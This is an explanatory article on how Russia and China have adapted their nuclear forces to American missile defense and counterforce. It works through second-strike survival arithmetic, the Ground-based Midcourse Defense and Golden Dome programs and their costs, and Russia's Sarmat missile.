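# How Russia and China have responded to American missile defense and counterforce

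## How a second strike can be lost and restored

Russia and China have rebuilt their nuclear forces over the past two decades, each saying that it must be able to retaliate after an American first strike. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with Moscow that kept each side's defenses against long-range missiles small. Russia has since developed several new kinds of nuclear delivery system. China has more than doubled its warheads since 2020 and has dug hundreds of underground silos for housing and launching missiles. To judge how much these changes help each country retaliate, we have to calculate which weapons would survive an attack and what would happen to them afterwards.

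### Why the survivors matter

Owning nuclear weapons does not by itself deter an attack, because an enemy may be able to destroy them first. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence depends on the ability to carry out a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by the forces that survive an enemy's first attack. He disputed a journalist's remark that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would make aggression folly even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He put the chance of one such bomber surviving the attack, even in a very strong shelter, at about one in a million.

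Wohlstetter listed six requirements for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defenses there, and destroy its targets despite any shelters. If it fails to meet any one of these, the retaliation fails. President Kennedy's 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quoted in an article on deterrence, named two of the six, surviving the first strike and penetrating the enemy's defenses. An attacker can use counterforce to prevent the first and missile defense to prevent the second.

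Counterforce attacks are meant to keep an enemy's weapons from surviving to retaliate, and they target those weapons and their command system rather than cities. In *Counterforce Revisited* (2005), Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter count weapon stores, launch sites, airfields, communications and leaders among the targets. Missile defense is meant to stop the surviving weapons from getting through. Glaser and Fetter (2016) treat the two as parts of one strategy, damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy can do by destroying its weapons before launch or intercepting them afterwards.

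### What there is to destroy

The large nuclear powers spread their long-range weapons over land, sea and air. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes the American "triad" of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 km), ballistic missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. An attacker can locate a silo but needs a very close hit to destroy it. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles are fragile but hard to find. Bombers can take off on an alarm and, unlike missiles, turn back if it was false. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia has about 892 warheads on land-based missiles, 704 on submarine missiles and 200 at bomber bases.

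Those are deployed warheads, meaning those on missiles or at bomber bases. A country's stockpile also includes warheads that the military stores for its missiles and aircraft, but not retired ones awaiting dismantlement. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count since updated to the start of 2026, lists 1,796 deployed long-range warheads in a stockpile of 4,400 for Russia, 1,670 in a stockpile of 3,700 for the United States, and 34 in a stockpile of 620 for China. China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

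Whether an estimate of retaliation should count the whole stockpile or only the deployed warheads depends on how much warning a country has. A stored warhead counts only if it is loaded onto a missile or bomber before the attack lands. The stockpile is the better guide if there are weeks of warning, up to the number of warheads the missiles and bombers can carry, and the deployed force is the better guide if there is no warning.

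### The arithmetic

Expected retaliation, the average number of warheads that would arrive if the same war could happen many times over, is a product:

*warheads × share that survives × share that launches and works × share that gets past defenses*

A silo's chance of surviving depends partly on how many warheads the attacker aims at it. If one warhead destroys a silo with probability *k*, then *n* warheads destroy it with probability 1 − (1 − *k*)^*n*, since the silo survives only if all of them fail. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, examined the case that alarmed American planners at the time, a Soviet attack on the 1,000 Minuteman silos. In their calculation, one Soviet warhead had a 63 percent chance of destroying a silo, and two had an 86 percent chance. If a quarter of the Soviet missiles failed, the chance with two warheads fell to 72 percent.

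Accuracy has improved greatly since then. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimates that one American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. At 90 percent each, two warheads have a 99 percent chance of destroying the silo.

The launch term accounts for missiles that break down and orders that never arrive. Strategists call an attack decapitation if it kills the leaders who can order retaliation or cuts them off from the crews. Such an attack could bring the launch term close to zero even if most of the missiles were undamaged.

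Retaliating warheads must then get past missile defenses. The American system for protecting the homeland uses midcourse interceptors, which try to hit a warhead while it coasts through space after powered flight and before re-entry. If each interceptor succeeds with probability *q*, a warhead that meets *m* of them gets through with probability (1 − *q*)^*m*. By this formula, even mediocre interceptors can make a good defense if enough are fired at each warhead. Four that each work half the time would stop 94 percent of warheads. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) pointed out that the official claim of effectiveness well into the "high 90s" assumed four interceptors per target.

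The table gives the number of warheads that would arrive on average in an example with invented rates. Every missile works and carries one warhead, and a first strike destroys 90 percent of the force. The attacker has 44 interceptors (the number in the American force that Glaser and Fetter describe) and fires four at each warhead it tries to intercept, with *q* = 0.5.

| | Force of 20 | Force of 400 |
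|---|---|---|
| No first strike, no defense | 20 | 400 |
| Defense only | 9.7 | 390 |
| First strike only | 2 | 40 |
| First strike and defense | 0.13 | 30 |

If the defense fires four interceptors at each warhead, its 44 interceptors can engage 11 warheads. Against an intact force of 20, nine warheads arrive unopposed. If a first strike leaves only two of the 20, the defense can engage both, and the chance that at least one lands is about one in eight. A force of 400 has 40 warheads left after a first strike. Of these, 29 arrive unopposed, and on average less than one of the other 11 gets through.

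A defense too thin to stop even a small intact force can still be quite good at stopping what remains of that force after a first strike. Glaser and Fetter report that China worries that American defenses, whatever their stated purpose, could in the long run undermine its ability to retaliate after an American nuclear attack. In their own estimate for the China of a decade ago, 25 mobile missiles survive and 80 percent of those work, so China launches 20. If two interceptors meet each warhead, each with a 30 percent chance of stopping it, about 10 warheads would reach the United States. China's force has long since outgrown these assumptions.

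### What the example hides

The formulas assume that each shot succeeds or fails independently, but real shots share causes of failure. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening 1999) multiplies the interceptor formula by the probability that the system tracks the warhead and recognizes it as one, because all the interceptors miss if that step fails. If it fails one time in five (another invented rate), expected arrivals from the force of 20 rise from 0.13 to 0.5, and adding interceptors cannot bring them below 0.4.

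One reason for the caution is the American Patriot interceptor's record in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi missiles broke up and swerved in flight because they were badly made, and Wilkening puts the Patriot's success rate at 9 to 25 percent, possibly lower, which is much worse than engineers had estimated.

Decoys weaken the defense even more. In space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If each of the two surviving missiles released nine decoys that the defense could not tell from warheads, the defense would face 20 objects and could engage 11. Even with no extra warheads, the expected number to get through would rise from 0.13 to nearly one.

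The attacker's calculations are just as uncertain. A wrong estimate of a missile field's position, or an unexpected wind over it, pushes every warhead aimed there off target in the same direction. Dust and debris from one explosion can also wreck the next warhead to arrive, which planners call fratricide. Bunn and Tsipis found that if accuracy, reliability, yield, silo strength and fratricide all turned out somewhat worse for the Soviet attacker than expected, the share of Minuteman silos destroyed would fall from 72 to 45 percent. They thought this uncertainty was itself a strong deterrent, because anyone considering such an attack has to weigh the worst plausible outcome as well as the average one.

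The table also holds the 90 percent fixed for both forces, which overstates the attacker's capability. At two warheads per silo, attacking 20 silos takes 40 warheads and attacking 400 takes 800, nearly half of what the United States has deployed.

The calculation also assumes that each missile carries one warhead. Many missiles carry several, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), each with its own target. MIRVs are a cheap way to add warheads, but they make each missile a better target. If the 400 warheads were on 40 missiles, an average of 40 warheads would still survive, but the attacker would need only a tenth as many warheads and would have about a 1.5 percent chance of destroying every missile. Against 400 separate silos, that chance is practically zero.

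Glaser and Fetter distinguish between how many warheads must reach the United States to defeat damage limitation and how many are needed for deterrence. For damage limitation, they set a range from ten warheads on ten cities to the equivalent of 40 one-megaton explosions, enough to kill about a fifth of the American population. An attacker who cannot get the damage below that range gains little by striking. Deterrence probably takes far fewer warheads, since there is hardly anything an American president would do if it meant losing even one city.

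In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modeled a Soviet strike on China in 1984 and American strikes in 2000 and 2010. He found Chinese retaliation "far from assured" in all three cases and concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence must have been very low. If so, even the force of 20 in the table has some deterrent effect. Relying on so small a force is riskier in a severe crisis, however, when the opposing leader may already expect it to be launched. As Glaser and Fetter put it, that leader must choose between possibly suffering a first strike and certainly suffering a second strike, and has more reason to go first if the second strike seems likely to be small.

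### Five responses

A government that finds its expected retaliation too small can try to increase any factor in the product. This gives it five possible responses, and each of the Russian and Chinese programs uses one or more of them.

A small nuclear power can restore its second strike by building more warheads. In the example, the defense can engage every warhead that survives the first strike as long as the arsenal has no more than 110, and ten additional warheads add only about 0.06 expected arrivals. Beyond 110, the interceptors run out, and every ten additional warheads add one expected arrival. A small nuclear power facing a limited defense therefore has a reason to expand well past the point where the defense is exhausted, even if it doesn't want to match the attacker's numbers.

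A country can make its weapons harder to find or destroy, with stronger silos, mobile launchers or quieter submarines. Experts disagree about how long hiding will work. In the Gulf War, the United States flew roughly 1,000 sorties against Iraq's 30 or so mobile launchers without one confirmed kill. Lieber and Press reply that sensors and data processing have improved greatly since then, and that no basing method is inherently safe. Glaser and Fetter think that decoys, tunnels and jamming still favor the side that hides, provided it moves its missiles out of their garrisons early in a crisis. Hiding alone would not be enough for the force of 20, because even if twice as many missiles survived, expected arrivals would rise only to 0.25.

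A country can keep its missiles from being destroyed in a first strike by launching on warning, which means retaliating after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. The force of 20 would then launch all its missiles and land nearly ten warheads, as if no first strike had happened. Glaser and Fetter estimate that the country would have thirty minutes or less to detect the attack, decide, send the order and fire, and closer to fifteen if the attack came from submarines. No procedure removes the risk of launching on a false alarm.

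A government can also try to evade the defense. It can get past interceptors with decoys, maneuvering warheads, or warheads cooled so that heat-seeking interceptors cannot detect them. It can also go around the defense by using something other than an ordinary ballistic missile, or by attacking from a direction that the radars do not cover. Perfect evasion would raise the force of 20 from 0.13 arrivals to two, but no higher, because evasion does not help the missiles that never left the ground.

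Finally, a government can attack the defense itself. Interceptors depend on a few large radars and on satellites, and these are much easier to hit than a warhead in flight. Glaser and Fetter judge that conventional weapons alone would give China a good chance of destroying the forward-based radars that help distinguish warheads from decoys. If that failed, China could set off a nuclear warhead in space. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km would leave a cloud of charged particles 440 km across, and early warning radars could not accurately track anything behind it.

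## American missile defense and counterforce since 2002

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. In 1974 they agreed to reduce this to one site each. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. It allowed new early warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward. Large radars take years to build, so a country with a nationwide network already in place could have broken out of the treaty quickly by adding interceptors. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, while the United States defended a missile field in North Dakota until 1976, when it closed the site soon after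 opening it.

A hundred interceptors could do little against thousands of warheads, so while the treaty held, neither government had to build more weapons just to get past the other's defense.

The United States justified leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by pointing to the threat from smaller enemies. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld reported that the country had underestimated the missile threat. According to *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a program history by the Washington think tank CSIS, that finding spurred Congress to pass the National Missile Defense Act of 1999, which committed the country to a defense against "limited" missile attack as soon as technology allowed. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains that people understood "limited" to mean a few unsophisticated missiles from a country such as North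 Korea, Iran or Iraq, or an accidental launch by Russia or China. President Clinton hoped to amend the treaty to permit such a system, but Russia was reluctant, and he left the decision on deployment to the next president. George W. Bush announced the withdrawal in December 2001, and it took effect six months later. Vladimir Putin objected, calling it a mistake. Bush ordered that the first interceptors enter service by 2004.

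### The ground-based interceptors

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is still the only system the United States has deployed to protect its mainland from ICBMs. It has 44 interceptors in silos, 40 in Alaska and four in California. Bush planned for 44. Obama capped the force at 30, then returned to 44 in 2013, and the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency installed the last of them in November 2017.

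An intercept of a North Korean missile would start with satellites and nearby radars detecting the launch within about a minute. The missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. It then releases its warhead, which coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes alongside the spent final stage, loose hardware and any decoys. Large radars track these objects, and a more precise radar is used to try to identify the warhead. Operators fire one or more interceptors toward a predicted meeting point. Each interceptor is a three-stage rocket that reaches about 7.2 km per second and releases a "kill vehicle" 1.4 meters long, which has infrared sensors and small thrusters. The kill vehicle selects an object, steers into its path and destroys it by collision. Its sensors first detect the objects as points of light about a minute before impact and cannot resolve their shapes until the last few seconds.

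Since 1999 the interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests. At that rate, four independent shots would stop a warhead 96 percent of the time. The American Physical Society physicists give several reasons to distrust that figure. The agency scripted the tests and scheduled every successful one for an hour when the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. Only two tests used a target with the range of an ICBM. Any decoys were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the difference into the kill vehicle in advance. The agency has never tried the system against several missiles at once. It has fired a salvo of interceptors only once, sending two from California at a single target from the Marshall Islands (Wasserbly, *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*).

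The agency disagrees. Its director called the first test against an ICBM-class target, in 2017, realistic and said it had replicated a threat that worried the agency, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. The agency also disputed the physicists' conclusions when they first published them in 2022. The Pentagon's independent testing office takes a middle position. It says the system can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures when all its sensors are working together.

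That last condition matters most, because nobody has solved the problem of telling warheads from decoys. An attacker can make balloons of aluminized plastic that look like the warhead to both radar and infrared sensors. It can also give every object a different appearance, or put the warhead inside a balloon, so that the defenders do not know what to look for. In 2012 a National Academies panel called telling warheads from decoys the most formidable challenge in midcourse defense. Sankaran and Fetter point out in *International Security* that the agency has not shown that it can beat countermeasures that cost next to nothing compared with an ICBM. Without a way to sort the objects, the defenders would have to fire four or five interceptors at each one that might be a warhead, and would soon run out. American intelligence judged in 1999 that Russia and China had already been working on such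 countermeasures for decades.

A new radar in Alaska, which the Space Force accepted for service in December 2025, can track several missiles for long periods, but it resolves less detail than the shorter-wavelength radars that the National Academies panel wanted. The Next Generation Interceptor will carry several kill vehicles on each rocket, which will let the defense attack more objects but won't help identify which ones to attack. According to CSIS, the Missile Defense Agency planned to field the interceptor in 2028, but after problems with its rocket motor, the first flight test is now due in 2029.

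### Aegis and the sites abroad

The Navy's Aegis system, which pairs a ship's radar with SM-3 interceptors, began as a defense against shorter-range missiles. The newest interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIA, may be fast enough to catch an ICBM's warhead if the ship is in the right place. Congress ordered a test, and in November 2020 a destroyer northeast of Hawaii hit a target of ICBM range. Although conditions were highly favorable, the ship had to move to a better position, and the interceptor had to steer harder than in any earlier test. To cover much territory, an Aegis ship would usually have to fire using data from distant radars, and the Government Accountability Office listed that among the problems still to solve. Decoys would fool these interceptors as they do the ground-based ones.

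But the Pentagon planned to have 60 Aegis ships capable of missile defense by the end of 2023, and together they could carry hundreds of the new interceptors. The American Physical Society group estimates that the total number of interceptors would then be much larger than the number of Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike. The ships can also move, so a rival cannot tell from their current positions where they would be in a war.

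Some American missile defenses are close to Russia and China. Bush planned to put ten ground-based interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to defend against a future Iranian ICBM. Obama dropped that plan and instead built land-based versions of Aegis in Romania and Poland. Washington said both plans were meant to counter Iran. Moscow objected that the interceptors might one day threaten its missiles, and that the land-based launchers, which are much like those on ships, could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles.

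The United States has two missile-tracking radars in Japan, and in 2017 it deployed a THAAD missile defense battery to South Korea. THAAD's interceptors have a range of only about 200 km, but Beijing objected mainly to the battery's radar, whose coverage could extend into China. A radar that close can track a missile as it releases its warhead and decoys, which is the best time to tell them apart. Such a site can therefore contribute more to the defense of the American homeland than the range of its interceptors suggests.

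### Better weapons for a first strike

American weapons have also become much better at destroying missiles before launch, mainly because they have become more accurate. The distance at which a warhead can crush a silo grows only with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving the average miss helps as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. The Trident II missile, which entered service on submarines in 1990, typically lands within about 100 meters of its aim point, while its predecessor missed by several hundred.

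A new fuze then improved the smaller and more numerous of the two main submarine warheads. An ordinary fuze sets off the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead flying slightly long passes over the silo and explodes too far beyond it. The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude shortly before it re-enters the atmosphere, works out how far off course it is, and adjusts the height of the explosion so that a long shot goes off above the silo, close enough to destroy it. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) estimated that the fuze raised one warhead's chance of destroying a very hard silo from about 50 percent to 86 percent, roughly the chance with three of the older warheads. Russia then had 136 ICBM silos. If two warheads were aimed at each and no missiles failed, an attack with the older fuze would leave 34 silos intact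 on average, and one with the new fuze would leave fewer than three. The Navy added the fuze while refurbishing existing warheads, so the improvement would not have shown up in a count of American warheads.

The United States has also kept working on bombs for targets that missiles are poorly suited to destroy. Kristensen and Korda report that in 2025 it finished the first B61-13, a bomb for hard targets and large areas. Because bombers take hours to arrive, the bomb is more useful against a buried command post than against a missile that could launch in the meantime.

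Conventional weapons can now carry out some counterforce strikes. The Navy converted four ballistic missile submarines to carry up to 154 Tomahawk cruise missiles each, and the Bush administration's 2001 nuclear review put nuclear and conventional strike weapons into a single category. A president might order a conventional strike in a crisis where a nuclear one was unthinkable. But cruise missiles are slow, and their conventional warheads must hit a silo almost exactly to do serious damage. They are a greater threat to radars, communications, and any mobile launchers that have been located.

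The hard part of destroying mobile missiles and submarines is finding them. Radar satellites can see vehicles at night and through cloud, drones can watch a stretch of road for hours, and software, increasingly AI, sorts the images. At sea, the United States listens for submarines with microphones on the ocean floor and sends its own attack submarines to follow them out of port. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Austin Long and Brendan Green, 2015) uses declassified records and interviews to argue that American forces tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War far better than outside experts believed.

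### The calculations of Lieber and Press

Lieber and Press considered these developments together in *The End of MAD?* (2006). MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Lieber and Press modeled a surprise American attack on all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces. They assigned the most accurate warheads to the hardest targets and the fastest to the forces that could react soonest. They also assigned at least one submarine warhead or stealthy cruise missile to every Russian weapon, because these might arrive undetected through gaps in Russia's warning network.

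In Lieber and Press's model, an American attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian silo, mobile missile, bomber base and submarine. The result held if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than they assumed, or only 70 percent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder. China was an easier target because its 18 ICBMs were in fixed positions, unfueled and kept apart from their warheads. Lieber and Press added that American missile defenses made the most sense as a complement to such an attack.

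The result depends most heavily on the assumption of surprise. In the model, the attack came while Russia was at its peacetime level of readiness, with most mobile missiles in their garrisons and most submarines in port. In a serious crisis Russia would disperse both, and it could launch on warning if its radars detected the attack. Lieber and Press conceded that a real attack would be highly uncertain and that their result did not guarantee success. Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, replied in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States was not seeking a first-strike capability and had been cutting the forces it would need for one. Flory's reply addressed intent, but a Russian planner would still have had to consider what the remaining forces could do.

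In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press examined the sensors that threaten mobile missiles as well as the gains against silos. They calculated that radar satellites and drones could together watch most of North Korea's roads. They also argued that accuracy makes smaller nuclear weapons sufficient. In one scenario, the United States attacks five hardened sites in North Korea with powerful warheads that explode at ground level, and the fallout kills two to three million people on the peninsula. Accurate low-yield bombs that explode in the air would kill fewer than 100, so a president might consider using them even if he would never order the deadlier attack.

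Glaser and Fetter reply that mobile missiles can still hide, which challenges the claims about sensors but not the rest of the argument. The silo calculations rest on well-understood physics and on missiles that the Navy has tested many times. The claims about mobile missiles and submarines depend on how often American forces know where each one is, which outsiders cannot check. Tracking every launcher in Russia or China would also be a much larger job than in North Korea, a small country with few roads. There is therefore good evidence that silos became vulnerable, but much weaker evidence that mobile missiles and submarines did. Still, a government that must protect its last few dozen weapons cannot check American tracking either, and has reason to assume the worst.

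### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger defense, soon renamed Golden Dome. The executive order called for protection against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which includes Russia and China as well as North Korea. It also called for interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty had forbidden. These satellites would ram an ICBM during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. Its bright exhaust is easy to see then, and it has not yet released its warheads or decoys, so a working boost-phase defense would not have to tell them apart.

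For more than a year the Pentagon disclosed little about what it would build. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, described two stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due in 2028, is much more modest than the order. It would connect existing sensors and interceptors into a defense against attacks by small states and attempts at decapitation. The second, due in 2035, would add newer technology, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

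The space interceptors are at an early stage, and no contractor has yet been required to hit a missile with one. The Space Force is running a contest with about $3.2 billion in prizes. In August 2026 Guetlein said that 12 contractors had passed the first of four milestones, which involved ground tests of components. Next they must launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space. These flight tests begin in 2027, and each team that succeeds will receive $126 million.

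Other parts of Golden Dome are further along. In July 2026 the Pentagon's Space Development Agency announced deals worth up to $1.75 billion for 36 more missile-tracking satellites (Dinner, 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*). The program office has also tested the command software several times. Its deputy director said the software "passed with flying colors", but details of the tests are scarce (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

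The program's funding is less certain. Congress gave it nearly $25 billion in 2025. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for only $398 million through the regular budget and $17.1 billion through a one-time bill that may never pass. Senate appropriators objected to this in November and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget. Guetlein had warned in August that the dispute put the whole program at risk.

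### Where the $1.2 trillion comes from

The most commonly cited cost estimate for Golden Dome, $1.2 trillion, comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The Pentagon would not brief CBO's analysts on the design, so *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates the cost of a hypothetical system that would do roughly what Trump's order asked. That system has one layer of interceptors in space and three on the surface, and the estimate covers 20 years of building and operating it, in 2026 dollars.

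Space interceptors account for $743 billion of the total. CBO assumed a constellation of 7,800, enough to take two shots at each of ten missiles launched together, according to the extracts in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Each satellite costs $22 million on average and lasts about five years, because the thin air at its low altitude drags it down. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years therefore takes about 30,000 satellites. Launches make up less than 5 percent of this layer's cost, so cheaper rockets would not change the estimate much. Without the space layer, the system would cost $448 billion.

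Guetlein puts the cost of the actual program at $185 billion over ten years and says that outside estimators misunderstand it. His figure and CBO's cover different periods and probably different systems. CBO suggests that the Pentagon may be planning something smaller or expecting other budgets to pay for part of it. Defense One (2026) reported that Guetlein also told Congress the boost-phase interceptors will not go into production if they prove unaffordable. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimates a cost of $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mostly on how many interceptors go into space.

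### Why large salvos need so many satellites

That number depends on how many missiles an enemy can launch at once. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, work through the reasoning with a model from 1990. An interceptor can catch a missile only if it is close enough when the missile takes off:

*reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − release time)*

Release time is how long the defense needs to detect the launch, identify it and fire. If a solid-fuel Chinese missile burns for 190 seconds and the release time is 30 seconds, an interceptor that flies at 4 km per second has 160 seconds and can reach 640 km. The satellites that carry the interceptors orbit too low to stay above China, so at any moment most of them are over an ocean or another continent. If the orbits spread the satellites evenly between about 42 degrees north and south, just far enough to cover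 China's northernmost silo field, roughly one in 270 is within 640 km of a given silo, so the defense needs about 270 satellites to take one shot at one missile.

Those 270 satellites can engage several missiles launched ten minutes apart, because new satellites keep moving into range, but missiles launched together each need their own interceptor overhead at the same moment. The table shows the results of this simplified calculation, assuming one shot per missile. The last row is for the 110 silos of the Hami field in western China, and the last column is for a missile with a faster-burning engine.

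| Missiles launched together | Satellites needed, 190-second burn | Satellites needed, 100-second burn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 2,700 | 14,000 |
| 110 | 29,000 | 154,000 |

Firing two shots at each missile would double every number. Silos spread over a wide area are easier to cover because different satellites can reach different silos, but silos in one field are so close together that mostly the same satellites have to cover them all.

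Small differences in assumptions explain why experts' totals vary so much. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, the American Physical Society estimated that defending against a salvo of ten solid-fuel North Korean missiles would take about 40,000 interceptors, five times CBO's number for ten missiles. Stein and colleagues infer that CBO assumed a release time of around 15 seconds, while an earlier American Physical Society study allowed 45. Fifteen seconds leaves no real time for a person to decide, and an automatic system that fast might fire at a peaceful space launch.

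Even on CBO's figures, the attacker has the easier task. If stopping ten missiles requires 7,800 satellites, stopping an eleventh requires another 780, which would cost the defender about $17 billion roughly every five years. The attacker can also shorten its missiles' burn time or shoot down satellites to open a gap. Space interceptors look better against Russia's heavy liquid-fuel missiles, which burn longer and are based in smaller groups. Stein and colleagues estimate that a constellation to counter one such missile field would cost about $4 billion. However, it would intercept many of the missiles only after they had released most of their warheads.

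### What rivals have to plan for

American officials have said for two decades that their defenses are meant for small attacks and cannot stop a large one, and the evidence supports them. Forty-four interceptors that have trouble with decoys would not make much difference to a Russian attack. CBO thinks Russia or China could overwhelm even a far bigger system, its $1.2 trillion design, with the nuclear forces they already have.

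That judgment, however, applies to an intact force, not to what would be left after a first strike. The defense may also grow. In 2016 Congress struck the word "limited" from its description of the attacks that the system should defend against, and Trump's order named peer adversaries. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* describes the Next Generation Interceptor as a weapon against advanced Russian and Chinese missiles as well as North Korean ones. James Miller, a Pentagon policy chief under Obama, warned in 2019 that once the new Aegis interceptors joined the homeland defense, China and Russia would have to expect many hundreds of interceptors by 2025 to 2030. He predicted that China's arsenal would grow substantially as a result.

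The forecast could also overestimate future American defenses. The United States has canceled space interceptors before, and a former Pentagon official now doubts that Golden Dome will outlast Trump's presidency, according to *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman 2026). A rival that builds its forces to counter the full design may be preparing for a system that never exists. Waiting to find out is risky, though, because missiles and submarines take many years to develop and then stay in service for decades. The United States now expects to keep its Minuteman III missiles, which date from 1970, until at least 2050. No treaty has limited American missile defenses since 2002, so a Chinese official choosing a missile force today has to consider how large those defenses could be in the 2040s.

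## Sarmat, Avangard and China's 2021 orbital test

In his annual address to parliament on March 1, 2018, Vladimir Putin announced a series of new nuclear weapons. He said Russia was building all of them in response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and the missile defenses that followed. In RFE/RL's annotated transcript, *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, he lists the interceptors in Alaska and California, the sites in Romania and Poland, and 35 warships. He said that if Russia did nothing, the United States might eventually be able to intercept every Russian missile.

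Hruby (2019) estimates in *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems* that Putin spent about 45 minutes, or 40 percent of the address, on the weapons. Two of them, Sarmat and Avangard, were new ways to get nuclear warheads past interceptors on the way to the United States. Sarmat is a heavy ICBM. Avangard is a hypersonic glide vehicle, which carries a warhead. A rocket boosts it to high speed, and it then glides and maneuvers in the upper atmosphere. Putin also announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Kinzhal, a short-range missile launched from a fighter jet. The jet and missile have a combined range of up to about 2,000 km. Kinzhal is a regional weapon, like the Tsirkon cruise missile and the Oreshnik ballistic missile that Russia has unveiled since, and would add little to Russia's ability to retaliate against the United States.

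Putin argued that American defenses mainly counter weapons on ballistic trajectories, the arcs that warheads follow when only gravity acts on them. Russia could therefore give its ballistic missiles more warheads and decoys than the defenses could handle, or build weapons that do not fly in arcs. In 2021 China tested a vehicle that, according to American officials, circled the Earth before gliding to its target.

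### How Sarmat would get past the defense

Sarmat is a liquid-fuelled missile that weighs more than 200 tonnes and fits into the silos of the missile it replaces, the Soviet-era Voevoda, which NATO calls the SS-18 Satan. Hruby found reports that Sarmat carries from three to 24 warheads. In *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*, Shoaib (2026) gives a Russian figure of up to 15. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) expect up to ten plus decoys, about the same as the Voevoda, and Hruby points out that with ten warheads Sarmat will be very similar to the older missile. Most reports put Sarmat's total explosive power at about 8 megatons.

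Even ten warheads on one missile would be a serious problem for the American defense. The Voevoda has room for 14 objects, and Kristensen and colleagues believe it carries ten warheads and four decoys. Suppose Sarmat carries the same mix and the defense cannot tell the decoys from the warheads. If the defense fires four interceptors at each object, its 44 interceptors could engage only 11 of the 14. If each interceptor works half the time, between two and three of the ten warheads would get through on average, compared with fewer than one if the missile carried no decoys. All ten warheads from a second Sarmat would get through, because the first would have used up the interceptors.

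In *STRATDELA Special #19*, Russian arms analyst Dmitry Stefanovich describes a national tradition of building missiles with huge payloads so that the few that get through can still do unacceptable damage, though he dislikes such designs. They also look threatening to the United States, because a missile with ten powerful warheads is well suited to attacking American silos. nonproliferation.eu's *Launches updates* (2026), by two French analysts, lists attacking silos as one of Sarmat's purposes, alongside retaliation after a surprise attack.

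Putin also said that Sarmat has a short boost phase. That would greatly hinder space-based interceptors, which have to reach the missile while its engines are burning, but it makes no difference to midcourse interceptors. If the burn time fell from a hypothetical 300 seconds to 200, the defender would need about two and a half times as many satellites in orbit, assuming the interceptors fly at 4 km per second and the defense needs 30 seconds to fire. Hruby found Putin's claim puzzling, because liquid-fuel missiles usually burn longer than solid-fuel ones, and the reports about Sarmat's engine conflict with one another.

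### The route over the South Pole

The third claim was that Sarmat could attack over the South Pole. The shortest path from Russia to the United States crosses the Arctic, so most American missile-tracking radars face north or out over the oceans. The defense would have much less tracking data on a warhead arriving from the south, and without that data it could not guide its interceptors in Alaska and California to the target. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* observed that a video in the speech showed Sarmat taking this route and dropping its warheads on what looked like southern Florida.

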